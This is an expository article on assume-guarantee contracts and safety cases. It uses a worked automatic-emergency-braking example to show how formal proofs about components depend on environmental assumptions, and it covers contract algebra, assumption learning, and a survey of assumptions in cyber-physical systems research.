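# Assume-guarantee contracts in safety arguments: how proofs about components depend on claims about their environment

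## Why a proof about a component is conditional

An assume-guarantee contract pairs an assumption about the surroundings of one part of a system with a guarantee about that part's behaviour. The part must meet the guarantee only where the assumption holds. Engineers use such contracts to design and check large systems piece by piece. They matter for safety because a mathematical proof about one part is usually conditional in the same way. Someone must then show, mostly by measurement and judgement, that the condition holds in the real world.

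A *component* is a part of a system, such as a braking controller or the core of an operating system, that has defined inputs and outputs and that one can prove something about separately. Its *environment* is everything outside it. For the braking controller, this includes the road, the weather, the brakes, the distance sensor, the driver and the other programs on the car's computers.

A *formal proof* is a derivation in a logic with rules exact enough for a computer to check every step. It is about a model, which is a mathematical description of the component and the features of the environment that affect it. Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, point out that testing and simulation show correct behaviour only for the scenarios tried, whereas a proof covers every possible run of the model, even if there are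 infinitely many. They add that formal verification "cannot show whether or not the model is realistic".

### A braking controller and its proof

Take a car with an automatic emergency brake. This is a constructed example, with numbers chosen to keep the sums easy. The controller is a small program that continuously reads the measured distance to the nearest obstacle ahead and orders full braking when the reading falls to 46 m. Its guarantee is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle, provided that the car approaches from more than 60 m away. The proof rests on these assumptions:

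- The car travels at 20 m/s (72 km/h) or less.
- For any obstacle within 60 m, the measured distance is wrong by at most 2 m.
- Within 0.5 s of the order, the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s², and they keep doing so until it stands still.

The proof uses only school physics. In the worst case, the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the brakes take the full half second to act, so the car covers 10 m before it starts to slow. A car braking at a constant rate b from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, which here is 400/12 = 33.3 m, for a total of 43.3 m. Since the sensor may read up to 2 m too high, a reading of 46 m means the obstacle is at least 44 m away, which leaves about 0.7 m to spare. A lower speed or stronger brakes would only shorten the stopping distance. If the sensor reads low, the car brakes earlier than it needs to and stops short, which the guarantee permits.

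Mitsch and colleagues proved a result of this kind for a whole class of robot controllers, with curved paths and acceleration included. Their robot may accelerate or choose a new curve only if its distance to the nearest obstacle exceeds

v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

where A is the robot's greatest acceleration, b the least braking on which it can count, and ε the longest time that may pass before it reacts. For a car that does not accelerate, A is zero, the expression shrinks to v²/2b + εv, and the example's values give 43.3 m again.

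Mitsch and colleagues' model is a loop. In each round the controller brakes, stays put if it is already standing, or accelerates if the distance condition holds. The equations of motion then run for at most ε. The proof shows that the distance to the obstacle is greater than v²/2b at the start and remains so after every round. Because v²/2b is never negative, the robot never touches the obstacle. A property that every round preserves is called an invariant. Mitsch and colleagues had to find the invariants for their proofs by hand, although their theorem prover, KeYmaera, did 85% of the proof steps automatically.

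The theorem has the form F → [α]G, which means that if F is true at the start, G is true after every run of the program α. Here F says, roughly, that the robot starts from a standstill. The program α contains further conditions. The letters b and ε stand for bounds, and the proof holds for any positive values of them, but it does not establish that the brakes on a particular robot deliver b. The model may also contain tests that discard every run in which, say, an obstacle moves faster than some speed V, and the theorem does not cover those runs. Modellers have to use such tests with care. *On How to Not Prove Faulty Controllers Safe in Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022), which concerns the same logic, presents a faulty braking controller that can be proved safe because the modelled environment keeps moving the obstacle to suit what the controller has just done.

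### The same controller on a wet road

Suppose it has rained and the tyres can slow the car at only 4 m/s². The car is travelling at 20 m/s when the sensor reading reaches 46 m, but the obstacle is actually 44 m away. After the half-second delay, 34 m remain. The square of the speed at the obstacle is 20² − 2 × 4 × 34 = 128, so the car hits it at about 11.3 m/s, or 41 km/h. Even if the sensor reads 2 m short and the obstacle is 48 m away, the car still hits it at 9.8 m/s.

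The proof contains no error, but the theorem does not cover a car with such weak braking. Rereading the proof would therefore not reveal the fault, and a second theorem prover would confirm the result.

A stronger proof can cover worse conditions, but it is still conditional. Mitsch and colleagues extend their models to include error in the robot's measured position and, in another version, effective braking that falls to a fraction of its nominal value, as happens when wheels slip. If a wet road reduces braking in the example to two thirds of 6 m/s², the stopping distance grows from 43.3 m to 60 m. To be sure of stopping, the controller would have to brake at a reading of 62 m, but the sensor's error has no guaranteed bound beyond 60 m. The designer needs a better sensor or a slower car (with the old trigger, about 16.8 m/s is still safe at 4 m/s²). Either change yields a sound proof for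 wet roads, but that proof assumes that the car can always brake at 4 m/s² or more, which is false on ice.

Moving obstacles also increase the required distance. If a pedestrian may walk towards the car at 2 m/s, the corresponding formula gives 51 m on the dry road. The guarantee is also weaker, because it allows collisions as long as the robot is stationary when they occur. Proving that the robot also leaves a moving obstacle enough room to stop requires a bound on the obstacle's reaction time and another on its braking. A designer can thus get a stronger guarantee by assuming more, but every version of the proof assumes something about the robot's environment.

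Another option is to monitor the system while it runs. Mitsch and colleagues describe a monitor that compares sensor readings with the behavior the model allows and triggers a fail-safe action, such as stopping, when the two don't match. This may work well for a robot that meets an unexpectedly fast obstacle. It helps much less with the car on the wet road, because the monitor can detect the weak braking only once the car brakes, and braking is the fail-safe action.

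The same pattern appears outside vehicles. seL4 is a microkernel, the small innermost part of an operating system, and its developers have proved that its C code behaves as specified. On some processor types, the proof also covers the binary code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind this result. The proof assumes that about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (for ARM processors) and about 1,200 lines of kernel start-up code are correct. It also assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts, and that no device other than the processor and its memory unit writes over the kernel's memory. The proof replaces trust in many thousands of lines of code with trust in a few specific things that a person can examine, and further proofs could remove several of these assumptions. But the developers hold that some assumptions about the physical world will always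 remain, and that people must validate them by other means. For example, a cosmic ray that flips a bit in memory is enough to void the proof's prediction. They advise anyone who doubts the proof to worry about these assumptions, which are "much more likely to cause problems" than the checking of the proof.

### From assumptions to claims

A safety case has to support the assumptions that a proof needs only to state. A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The more general term, *assurance case*, also covers security and other properties. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) distinguishes claims, evidence and argument. A *claim* is a statement about the system that is true or false and needs support. *Evidence* is what people have observed, measured or analysed. The *argument*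 connects the two, usually through layers of subclaims, each of which supports a claim above it.

For the car, the top claim might be that it does not run into stationary obstacles on the roads for which its maker sells it. One subclaim is that the controller meets its guarantee whenever the assumptions hold, and the machine-checked proof is excellent evidence for this. Another is that the program in the car behaves like the one in the model. The remaining subclaims are the assumptions that the car keeps to 20 m/s, that the sensor errs by no more than 2 m, and that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² in time. Evidence for these has to come from test tracks, sensor trials and knowledge of the roads.

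Rushby argues that an assumption differs little from any other subclaim, because a claim stands only if everything beneath it is true. He also distinguishes reasoning steps, in which subclaims support a higher claim, from evidential steps, in which evidence supports a subclaim. He would like every reasoning step to be strictly deductive, so that all the doubt lies in the evidential steps, where people can weigh it. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible. The braking example comes close to his ideal, since the step from the subclaims to a safe stop is mostly arithmetic. It is still a safety case rather than a proof, because no derivation can establish how much grip a road will have next winter.

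Sound evidence can also fail to support the claim it is used for. UN Regulation No. 152 governs automatic emergency braking in cars and light vans. A carmakers' proposal, OICA's *UN R152* (2021), was meant to ensure that road grip would not limit the braking system's performance during the test. This is a sensible way to test a braking system, but if the example's maker relied on such a test, it would support the 6 m/s² figure only on a surface with good grip, not in the rain.

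Safety cases began in industries where a single accident can kill many people. Britain's nuclear industry has used them since the Windscale accident of 1957, and 1965 legislation made them mandatory. Chemical plants followed after the explosion at Flixborough in 1974, which killed 28 people, and the release of dioxin at Seveso in 1976. After 167 men died on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988, the public inquiry made 106 recommendations. *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (Thompson and Taylor, 2018) quotes the first, which was that operators submit a safety case for each installation. *Safety Cases* (Wilkinson, 2002) explains that the operator writes the case because whoever creates a risk should manage it, and an independent regulator then challenges it. Wilkinson adds that inspectors quite often find an installation in a different state from the one its safety case describes.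 According to Rushby, British engineers added the explicit argument later, when they had to fit a computer-based reactor shutdown system into a safety case that had until then been a narrative about the design.

When a safety case rests partly on proofs, how do the assumptions of those proofs become claims that a particular person or team has to support? Does writing the assumptions down as contracts show which claim is weakest?

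The example shows why the second question needs care. For each assumption, one can calculate how far it can be violated before the car touches the obstacle, with every other quantity at its assumed limit.

| Assumption | Limit in the proof | Contact at about |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | at most 20 m/s | 20.2 m/s |
| Distance error | at most 2 m | 2.67 m |
| Delay before braking | at most 0.5 s | 0.53 s |
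| Braking | at least 6 m/s² | 5.88 m/s² |

By this measure speed is the most delicate assumption, since exceeding it by about 1% is enough to break the guarantee, although a car can measure its own speed fairly well and its software can enforce a limit. The braking assumption has about twice as much slack in percentage terms, but an ordinary rain shower reduces braking by a third. We can calculate the slack from the numbers in the contract, but to estimate how often the braking assumption will fail, we also need to know how often it rains.

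## What a contract states and how contracts combine

Programmers wrote contracts for single pieces of code long before anyone wrote them for cars. In 1969 Tony Hoare proposed a logic for programs whose basic statement, {P} S {Q}, means that if P is true when the program S starts, and S finishes, then Q is true at the end. P is the precondition and Q is the postcondition. In the mid-1980s Bertrand Meyer built the idea into the Eiffel programming language and called it *design by contract*, by analogy with a business deal. The code that calls a routine must make sure the precondition is true, and the routine must then make sure the postcondition is true when it finishes.

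Pre- and postconditions describe the start and end of a run, which is enough if nothing interferes in between. Programs that run at the same time and share memory can interfere with each other, so Cliff Jones's rely-guarantee method of 1981 added two conditions that apply throughout the run: which changes by other programs a program must tolerate, and which changes it may make to the memory they share. In the same year, Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy developed a similar method for processes that send each other messages.

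Cars and aircraft combine software with physical parts, and usually involve several companies. Manufacturers had come to buy whole subsystems from suppliers, and errors that surfaced only when the subsystems were combined caused delays and extra cost. *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems* (Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone, 2007) develops a theory in which a contract separates the suppliers' responsibilities in advance. The theory covers software, electronics and mechanics because it describes all of them as sets of possible runs. It drew on Werner Damm's idea of a "rich component", whose specification includes its assumptions about its context. Damm also wanted each assumption to carry a label for the designers' confidence in it, according to *Some Algebraic Aspects of Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Incer, Benveniste and Sangiovanni-Vincentelli, 2023), but the pair (A, G) does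 not include that label.

### Contracts as sets of behaviours

A *behaviour* is a complete record of one possible run. For the car, it gives the speed, the true and measured distances, the brake order, the deceleration, the visibility and the state of the road at every moment. A property is the set of all behaviours that have it. A component is also a set, made up of all behaviours possible with that component in place. When components M₁ and M₂ work together, the possible behaviours are those that both allow, the intersection M₁ ∩ M₂.

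A component M *satisfies* the contract (A, G) if

M ∩ A ⊆ G

In words, the guarantee holds in every run of M in which the assumption holds. Equivalently, M ⊆ G ∪ ¬A, where ¬A is the set of all runs outside A. The contract therefore allows any behavior in runs outside A. On a wet road, for example, the braking controller satisfies its contract whether it brakes, does nothing, or accelerates into the obstacle.

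In the extreme case, no run of M lies in A. M then satisfies the contract whatever the guarantee, because M ∩ A is empty and the empty set is a subset of every set. For example, a component that holds the car at a steady 25 m/s satisfies the braking contract, because the contract's assumption limits the speed to 20 m/s. If the assumption contradicts itself, say by requiring a sensor error both below 2 m and above 3 m, every component satisfies the contract. In both cases the contract is satisfied only because its assumption is false, which is called *vacuous satisfaction*. Ruling this out requires a separate check that M ∩ A contains some runs.

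Because runs outside A never count against a component, the contracts (A, G) and (A, G ∪ ¬A) have the same implementations and accept the same environments. The second is the *saturated* form of the first. For the controller, the saturated guarantee reads "the car stops before the obstacle, or one of the assumptions was false". Saturation gives all equivalent contracts one common form and shortens the formulas, and the formulas for refinement, conjunction and composition below apply to saturated contracts. Kastenbaum, Boyer and Talpin, in *A Mechanically Verified Theory of Contracts*, used the proof assistant Coq to prove that saturation leaves the satisfying behaviours unchanged and that those three formulas do what theorists intend. (Their article's prose prints the formula for conjunction with ∪ and ∩ exchanged, but the machine-checked code has it right.)

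A contract is *consistent* if some component can implement it. In the bare algebra this requires only that G ∪ ¬A is not empty, which is a weak test, because a real component cannot choose its inputs. A more useful test is whether a component can keep the run in G for every sequence of inputs that A allows, choosing each output without knowing later inputs. *Towards Synthesis from Assume-Guarantee Contracts involving Infinite Theories* (2016) gives the example of a component that receives two numbers and must output a true-or-false value that depends on how they compare. The contract can be implemented if it assumes that the numbers are never equal, but not without that assumption. The braking contract likewise needs its condition that the car approaches from more than 60 m away, because no program could meet the guarantee if an obstacle could appear 10 m ahead of a car travelling at 20 m/s.

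*Compatibility* is the corresponding test for the environment. A contract is compatible if some environment meets its assumption (A ≠ ∅). Benveniste and colleagues call a set of components incompatible if every environment violates at least one component's assumption. Suppose the carmaker buys a motorway radar whose contract assumes a speed of at least 25 m/s. Each contract is compatible on its own, but no speed satisfies both the radar's assumption and the controller's.

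*Refinement* determines when one contract can replace another. C₁ refines C₂, written C₁ ≤ C₂, if

A₁ ⊇ A₂ and G₁ ⊆ G₂

so C₁ assumes no more and guarantees no less. Every component that satisfies C₁ then also satisfies C₂. If the contract for the car's brakes promises 6 m/s² within 0.5 s on a dry road, new brakes that deliver 7 m/s² within 0.4 s on dry and damp roads refine it, and the carmaker can fit them without looking at the controller again.

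Brakes that deliver 8 m/s² but take 0.6 s to act do not refine the contract. Yet a car with these brakes stops from 20 m/s in 12 + 25 = 37 m, compared with 43.3 m before. Refinement protects a designer who knows only a part's contract, but it also rejects some parts that would have worked. Refinement also needs a consistency check to confirm that some component can implement C₁. If none can, the requirement that all implementations of C₁ satisfy C₂ is vacuously true, as *Behavioural assume-guarantee contracts for linear dynamical systems* (2021) points out. Without this check, a supplier could formally refine the brake contract by promising 30 m/s² on any surface, which no brakes can deliver.

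*Conjunction* combines two contracts for the same component:

C₁ ∧ C₂ = (A₁ ∪ A₂, G₁ ∩ G₂)

The component must keep each promise whenever that promise's own assumption holds, so the combined contract accepts any environment that meets either assumption. The braking controller satisfies two such contracts with the same 46 m trigger. It is safe at up to 20 m/s with 6 m/s² of braking and, as the wet-road example showed, at up to 16 m/s with 4 m/s². Benveniste and colleagues use conjunction to combine a unit's normal mode, which assumes that one fault is absent, with its emergency mode, which assumes that another is absent. The combined contract assumes only that the two faults do not occur together.

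### The car as three contracts

*Composition* gives the contract of a system built from different components:

C₁ ∥ C₂ = ((A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂), G₁ ∩ G₂)

The assembled system delivers both guarantees. Its assumption would be A₁ ∩ A₂ if the components had nothing to do with each other, but each is part of the other's environment and may supply some of what the other assumes. The term ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂) accounts for this, because the outside world need not prevent runs that the components together already prevent. The underlying principle, which Incer and colleagues trace to Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, is that each component, together with the outside world, must form an acceptable environment for the other. For more than two components, *Contract-Based Decomposition of Temporal Logic Specifications for Networked Systems under Arbitrary Partitions* (2026) gives the same formula with the intersections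 taken over all of them.

The braking car needs three contracts.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | Speed at most 20 m/s; distance error at most 2 m for any obstacle within 60 m; braking of at least 6 m/s² within 0.5 s of the order, until standstill; obstacle stationary and approached from more than 60 m away | The car stops before it reaches the obstacle |
| Perception | Visibility of at least 60 m | Distance error at most 2 m for any obstacle within 60 m |
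| Brakes | Dry road | Braking of at least 6 m/s² within 0.5 s of the order, until standstill |

Applying the formula to these contracts gives an assumption that is correct but hard to read, with clauses about sensor errors and brake orders that nobody outside the system controls. *Pacti* (Incer, Badithela and colleagues, 2023) describes a software tool that turns such results into plain lists. The tool first sets aside what the paper calls failure terms, which are the runs in which a component breaks its guarantee although its assumption held. It then replaces each remaining assumption about another component's output with a condition on outside quantities that is strong enough to imply it, given what that other component assumes and guarantees. Sometimes no new condition is needed. The controller's assumption about distance error follows from the perception contract, so it disappears from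 the list, while the perception contract's own assumption, visibility, stays. The assumption about deceleration likewise follows from the brake contract, whose own assumption of a dry road stays on the list.

To *discharge* an assumption is to show that it holds, by another component's guarantee, a proof or evidence. In the car, two guarantees discharge two assumptions. The assembled system still promises to stop before the obstacle, and four assumptions remain:

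- The car travels at 20 m/s or less.
- The obstacle is stationary, and the car approaches it from more than 60 m away.
- Visibility is at least 60 m.
- The road is dry.

These are *residual assumptions*, which no component's guarantee discharges, so they need support from evidence about the world. The carmaker could add a speed limiter whose guarantee discharges the first assumption, but the limiter's contract would have its own assumption, perhaps about tyre size or the wheel-speed sensor.

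Composition replaces two of the controller's four assumptions, both figures that engineers can measure on a test track, with two conditions that depend on the weather. The composed contract still has four assumptions, but this is some progress because it is now easier to see when to expect the crash on the wet road. That crash violates "dry road" in the composed contract, whereas in the controller's contract it violated "at least 6 m/s²", which gives no indication of when it might happen.

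That gain depends on the brake supplier writing down the condition. If the supplier had omitted it, the same derivation would still have worked with three residual assumptions, and the composed contract would have looked stronger. Composition also does not show that the three components meet their contracts. If the sensor is sometimes wrong by 5 m in clear air, it does not meet the perception contract, and the conclusion about the car is unsupported even though every step of the algebra is correct.

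All four residual assumptions also have the same status in the set A, although a speed limit is much easier to enforce than dry weather. Damm's labels would have marked the difference. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) instead adds probabilities to the definitions.

### Components that rely on one another

Contracts can be composed, and *Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (Păsăreanu, Gopinath and Yu, 2018) explains the corresponding rule for proofs about components. If M₁ satisfies the property P whenever A holds, and M₂ guarantees A, then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P. This follows because M₂ ⊆ A, so M₁ ∩ M₂ ⊆ M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P.

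This avoids having to analyse the combined system, which can have as many states as the product of its parts' state counts. In the car, M₁ could be the controller and brakes, M₂ the perception system, and A the 2 m limit on the error. The perception system guarantees A only in good visibility, so the conclusion must also assume good visibility.

In this rule M₁ relies on M₂ but not the reverse, whereas real components often rely on each other. Suppose the sensor's error stays within 2 m only while the car travels at 20 m/s or less, because faster motion blurs the picture, and a speed controller keeps the car at or below 20 m/s only while the measured distances are accurate. Even if each supplier proves its own contract, those two proofs alone do not show that the assembled car always keeps both limits, because each proof assumes what the other component guarantees.

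The conclusion does not follow if the contracts are only "if the speed is always within its limit, the error is always within its limit" and the converse. In a run where both quantities exceed their limits at the same moment, both assumptions are false, so the run violates neither contract.

A stricter reading of the contracts, which divides time into steps, excludes this run. The perception contract now requires the error to be within its limit at step 0, and at any later step n if the speed was within its limit at every step before n. The speed contract requires the same with error and speed exchanged. If either limit were ever exceeded, there would be a first step at which this happened. It could not be step 0, because the contracts require both limits to hold there. It could not be a later step either, because both limits would have held at every earlier step, so the contracts would require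 both to hold at this one. Therefore neither limit is ever exceeded.

This is ordinary induction over time, starting at step 0, because each component relies only on what the other has already done. Many real components meet the stricter reading because they cannot respond to a failure before it occurs. The induction still works if only one component depends on the other's behaviour in the same step. If both do, they can fail together, and the induction no longer works.

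The argument also requires that any violation have a first bad step. Logicians call a property a *safety property* if every violation of it happens at some definite moment, as with "the error never exceeds 2 m". *Assume-Guarantee Reasoning for Safe Component Behaviours* (Chilton, Jonsson and Kwiatkowska, 2013) builds its framework for such properties on prefix-closed sets of runs, which contain every beginning of each run in them.

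A guarantee that something will *eventually* happen is different, because at any given moment it may still come true. Suppose the car has made an emergency stop. The brake controller guarantees that it will eventually release the brakes, assuming that the drive computer eventually reports that it is ready. The drive computer guarantees that it will eventually report, assuming that the brake controller eventually releases the brakes. Two programs can easily meet these contracts by each waiting for the other's signal and then acting. When they run together, they wait forever and the car never moves. Neither program breaks its contract at any step, and both contracts are vacuously satisfied over the endless run because both assumptions are false. Abadi and Lamport worked out in the 1990s when circular reasoning is valid. Their principle lets components rely on one another's safety properties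 but not on one another's eventual actions.

The composition formula handles the stuck car correctly. For these two contracts, the composed assumption is that at least one of the signals occurs, and the composed guarantee is that either both occur or neither does. Only the two programs can send the signals, so no outside environment can satisfy that assumption, and the composed contract is incompatible with every environment. Pacti is more restrictive because it returns an error for any two components whose assumptions each depend on the other's outputs, which also excludes circular arguments that induction would justify.

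### Computing the weakest assumption

The basic rule requires an assumption A but does not supply one. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe finding a suitable one as the main challenge of the method and typically a difficult manual process. In theory there is always a best choice, the *weakest assumption* P ∪ ¬M₁, which excludes the fewest runs. M₁ ∩ A ⊆ P is true exactly when A ⊆ P ∪ ¬M₁, so every assumption that works is a subset of the weakest one.

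For the braking controller, it follows from the stopping distance already calculated. Let v be the speed, τ the delay before the brakes act, b the deceleration and e the amount by which the sensor reads too high, all constant during the approach to a stationary obstacle. With the 46 m trigger, the car stops in time exactly when

vτ + v²/(2b) + e < 46

The separate limits in the controller's contract give 45.3 m, but they exclude some safe cases. The inequality also holds for the car at 16 m/s with 4 m/s² of braking (42 m) and for the slow but powerful brakes that failed the refinement test (39 m).

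Designers still have good reason to keep separate limits, because a brake supplier cannot promise to satisfy an inequality that also contains the sensor's error and the driver's speed. Incer and colleagues observe that industrial requirements and component datasheets are usually lists of conditions that must all hold. Once the designer has fixed the other quantities, an operation called the *quotient* gives the weakest contract for a missing component. At 20 m/s with a 2 m error, the brakes must satisfy 20τ + 200/b < 44, which the slow, powerful brakes also do.

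For software, the weakest assumption is rarely a formula that anyone could write down by hand. Jamieson Cobleigh, Dimitra Giannakopoulou and Corina Păsăreanu published an algorithm in 2003 that learns an assumption by trial and error. It works with finite-state models of M₁ and M₂ and a model checker, which is a program that searches all the states such a model can reach. The algorithm starts with a candidate A and repeats these steps:

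1. The model checker tests whether M₁ delivers P under A. If not, it returns a run that A should have excluded, and the algorithm revises A.
2. If M₁ passes, the model checker tests whether M₂ delivers A. If it does, the basic rule applies and the system has the property P.
3. If M₂ fails, the model checker returns a run of M₂ that lies outside A. The algorithm replays this run on M₁. If P fails, it has found a real fault in the system. If P holds, A was stricter than necessary, and the algorithm revises A to admit the run.

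Every candidate assumption is a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions that accepts some runs and rejects others. For finite-state components, the weakest assumption is also a finite automaton, so the process ends there at the latest. It often ends earlier, at an assumption that is stricter than the weakest one but that M₂ still meets. Păsăreanu and colleagues later clustered training data to propose assumptions for neural networks.

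An algorithm that computes or learns assumptions can only produce assumptions about quantities that appear in the model. If the model treats the road's grip as a constant, the algorithm will not produce the assumption that the road is dry.

With most contract tools, people choose the assumptions and the tool checks the result. AGREE verifies models of a system's architecture against the contracts of its components, and OCRA checks that the contracts of the parts refine the contract of the whole. Pacti computes the contract of the whole, but at first it could not handle statements about time. Narter, Zhao and Incer (2026), in *Computing GR(1) Assume–Guarantee Contracts*, added a class of such statements called Generalized Reactivity (1) (GR(1)). A GR(1) contract can specify what is true at the start, what is true at every step, and what happens again and again forever.

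Statements of the last type are easy to get wrong. An earlier design for an automated car assumed that traffic would repeatedly be free of urgent conditions and repeatedly be free of warning conditions. Narter and colleagues noticed that the two conditions could still alternate forever, so that one was always present and the car never moved. They replaced the assumption with a stronger one, that both conditions are repeatedly absent at the same time.

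The difficult part of computing a composed GR(1) contract is removing the internal variables. The composed assumption should be the weakest condition on the outside variables that suffices for every possible value of the internal ones. This condition sometimes can't be written in GR(1), so Narter and colleagues compute an approximation that is always sufficient but may be stronger than necessary. They checked their procedures against an exact method on thousands of small random problems and found no unsound result, but on the nontrivial problems the procedure for assumptions gave the exact answer only 35.3% of the time. Running time also rises steeply with the number of variables to remove. In one family of true-or-false problems, removing two variables took 0.06 s, removing six took 27 s, and removing eight took more than ten minutes.

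Their main example is also an emergency brake. A supervisor program reads the distance to an obstacle and sends the vehicle a speed command. It orders the vehicle to stop at 10 m or less, to slow down between 10 and 15 m, and to keep moving beyond 15 m, where the way counts as clear. The vehicle's contract assumes that any command to keep moving is for at least 2 m/s. But when the obstacle is between 15 and 20 m away, the supervisor's contract allows commands as low as one tenth of the distance per second, which is less than 2 m/s. Each contract is reasonable by itself, and reading either one alone would not reveal the conflict.

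The composed contract that Pacti produced contains a new assumption, that the obstacle is at least 20 m away whenever the way counts as clear. Narter and colleagues show that this is the weakest condition under which every such command is acceptable to the vehicle. Computing this contract and a quotient for the supervisor took less than a second.

The new assumption requires a distance of 20 m whenever the way is clear. Since every distance above 15 m already counts as clear, the distance may never lie between 15 and 20 m. A car driving towards an obstacle would have to skip that stretch between one time step and the next. The composed guarantee is valid, but it does not cover a car that passes through those 5 m normally. A designer should change the 15 m threshold or the 2 m/s minimum rather than look for evidence that obstacles keep out of the gap.

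## Assumptions that no proof can discharge

The composed contract for the braking car still assumes a dry road. A designer could try to prove that too, by modelling rainfall and how quickly water drains off tarmac, but the new proof would depend on assumptions about rain and drainage, so eventually someone has to check the assumptions by observing a real road.

### The world, the specification and the requirement

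In the 1990s Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson worked out how a program's specification relates to the effects that people want from it. Zave dates the mature form of their account to *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering*, which the two published in 1997. It uses three kinds of statement:

- The requirement R is a condition that the customer wants to be true in the world.
- The specification S is what the machine must do, stated only in terms of signals that it shares with the world.
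- The domain properties W describe how the world behaves regardless of what the machine does.

The three are related by

W, S ⊢ R

which means that one can derive R from W and S by logic. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E for W and insists that the derivation use no further knowledge of the environment. Any fact about the world on which an engineer silently relies therefore belongs in W. The relation has the same shape as M ∩ A ⊆ G, with S describing the component, W the assumption and R the guarantee.

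R and S express wishes, whereas W is supposed to describe facts. Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, illustrate this with a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The requirement is that nobody enters without paying. The machine cannot detect an entry, but it can detect coins and pushes, and it can lock and unlock the barrier. Since every entry follows a push, the machine must lock the barrier before the next unpaid push. They suppose that an investigation of the mechanism finds hydraulic damping, which guarantees at least 750 ms between a push and the entry, and another 10 ms before anyone can push again. S can therefore allow the machine up to 760 ms after a push to lock the barrier. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that uses some of this time, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

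No one could have derived the 760 ms figure by logic. If the damping wore out and pushes came 500 ms apart, a visitor could enter without paying even though the software met its specification.

In the braking car, R is that the car stops before it reaches a stationary obstacle, and S is that the controller orders full braking when the measured distance falls to 46 m. S covers only the reading and the order, so W has to cover everything between these and the obstacle, including tyres and rain. In the wet-road crash, the derivation was valid, the controller met S, and R was false, so something in W must have been false.

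The brake contract separates two claims. Engineers can check on a test track that the brakes deliver 6 m/s² on a dry road, but whether the road will be dry depends on where and when people drive.

Both claims use the word "dry", which the proof does not define. Jackson asks for a *designation* of every basic term, an informal rule for recognising what the term denotes in the world. A driver can apply the rule "No visible water on the surface" in advance, but it would count clear ice as dry. "A braked test tyre reaches 6 m/s²" fits the proof much better, but nobody can apply it to the next 44 m of road while driving. Such rules always leave hard cases, and Jackson argues that a claim that the system meets its requirement can be no more accurate than the match between the terms and the world.

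He traces part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant to a missing designation. A control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator actually showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve.

### What published proofs assume

Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, examined which assumptions researchers state when they prove things about cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. They distinguish an abstract guarantee Ĝ, which is about a model, from an operational guarantee G, which is about a real system in use. Their formula for the transfer from one to the other is

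(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

Here m is the model, x is material prepared in advance, such as training data or calibration records, w is the real system, and e is the environment in which it runs. All four together are u, and the sign ⊨ means "satisfies". If the model and the prepared material satisfy Ĝ, and the assumption A holds for this combination of model and reality, then the real system satisfies G.

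For the car, the theorem prover deals only with the first condition. The second concerns how well the model matches a particular car on a particular road, so it covers more than the assumption in the contract. For example, it also requires that the equations of motion describe the car well enough. Some assumptions involve all four elements, such as the assumption that the data a system receives in use follow the same statistical distribution as the data its makers used to train and calibrate it.

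In the formula, an assumption is a sufficient condition for the guarantee, although Li and colleagues call it a necessary one. The slow but powerful brakes, for example, violate the controller's assumption, but the car still stops in time. When an assumption fails, the proof no longer supports the guarantee, which may still be true.

The survey covers 104 papers from 2014 to 2024, of which 43 are on verification, 36 on control and 25 on runtime assurance, meaning checks and interventions while a system operates. Li and colleagues extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees in three steps:

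1. They marked passages that state a guarantee, the conditions behind it, or what happens if a condition fails. They looked for words such as "given" and "provided that" as well as "assume", and dropped statements that nothing could falsify, such as that the environment behaves reasonably.
2. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, which they revised until new passages fitted without further changes. They also tried to write each assumption in symbols and recorded what kinds of notation this took.
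3. They grouped the tags into four categories and counted which assumptions occur with which guarantees. Two people coded a sample of 10–20% as a check on consistency.

The 423 assumptions have 637 tags in total, because one assumption can have several, and the percentages here are shares of the tags. Modelling accounts for 53.8%, mostly conditions on the mathematical representation (35.5%) and on how closely it matches the real system (14.3%). External constraints, such as other agents, faults and the simulators a method relies on, make up 19.0%, and physical conditions 18.7%. Sensing and perception together make up 8.5%.

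Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee tags. Missed obstacles and outdated detections are well-known causes of unsafe behaviour, yet perception makes up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind feasibility or performance guarantees. Li and colleagues conclude that many analyses take good sensing for granted. They cite as an exception Liren Yang and Necmiye Ozay, who state in their safety proof how many measurements may go missing in any stretch of a given length.

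The two tags for neural networks fall under modelling, where they account for the remaining 4.0%. Most papers that use a network treat it as a generic function. The few explicit assumptions typically concern training or limit how fast the network's output can change with its input. When a guarantee involving a network fails, a reader often cannot tell whether the network was responsible.

Li and colleagues make four recommendations. Authors should say whether a guarantee depends on where the system starts, as the braking guarantee does with its 60 m, and how large the set of permitted starting states is. They should state what they require of sensors and perception, such as limits on noise and delay, and show how the result changes as these limits tighten or relax. For a neural network, they should report at least a few measurable properties and the conditions in which it is meant to work.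 Finally, they should express random uncertainty as probability, with separate figures for the accepted risk of failure in operation and the risk that the data collected beforehand were misleading. Terms for probability and statistics now make up 14.1% of the notation that the assumptions need, and many authors replace random variation with a fixed bound, like the 2 m in the braking contract.

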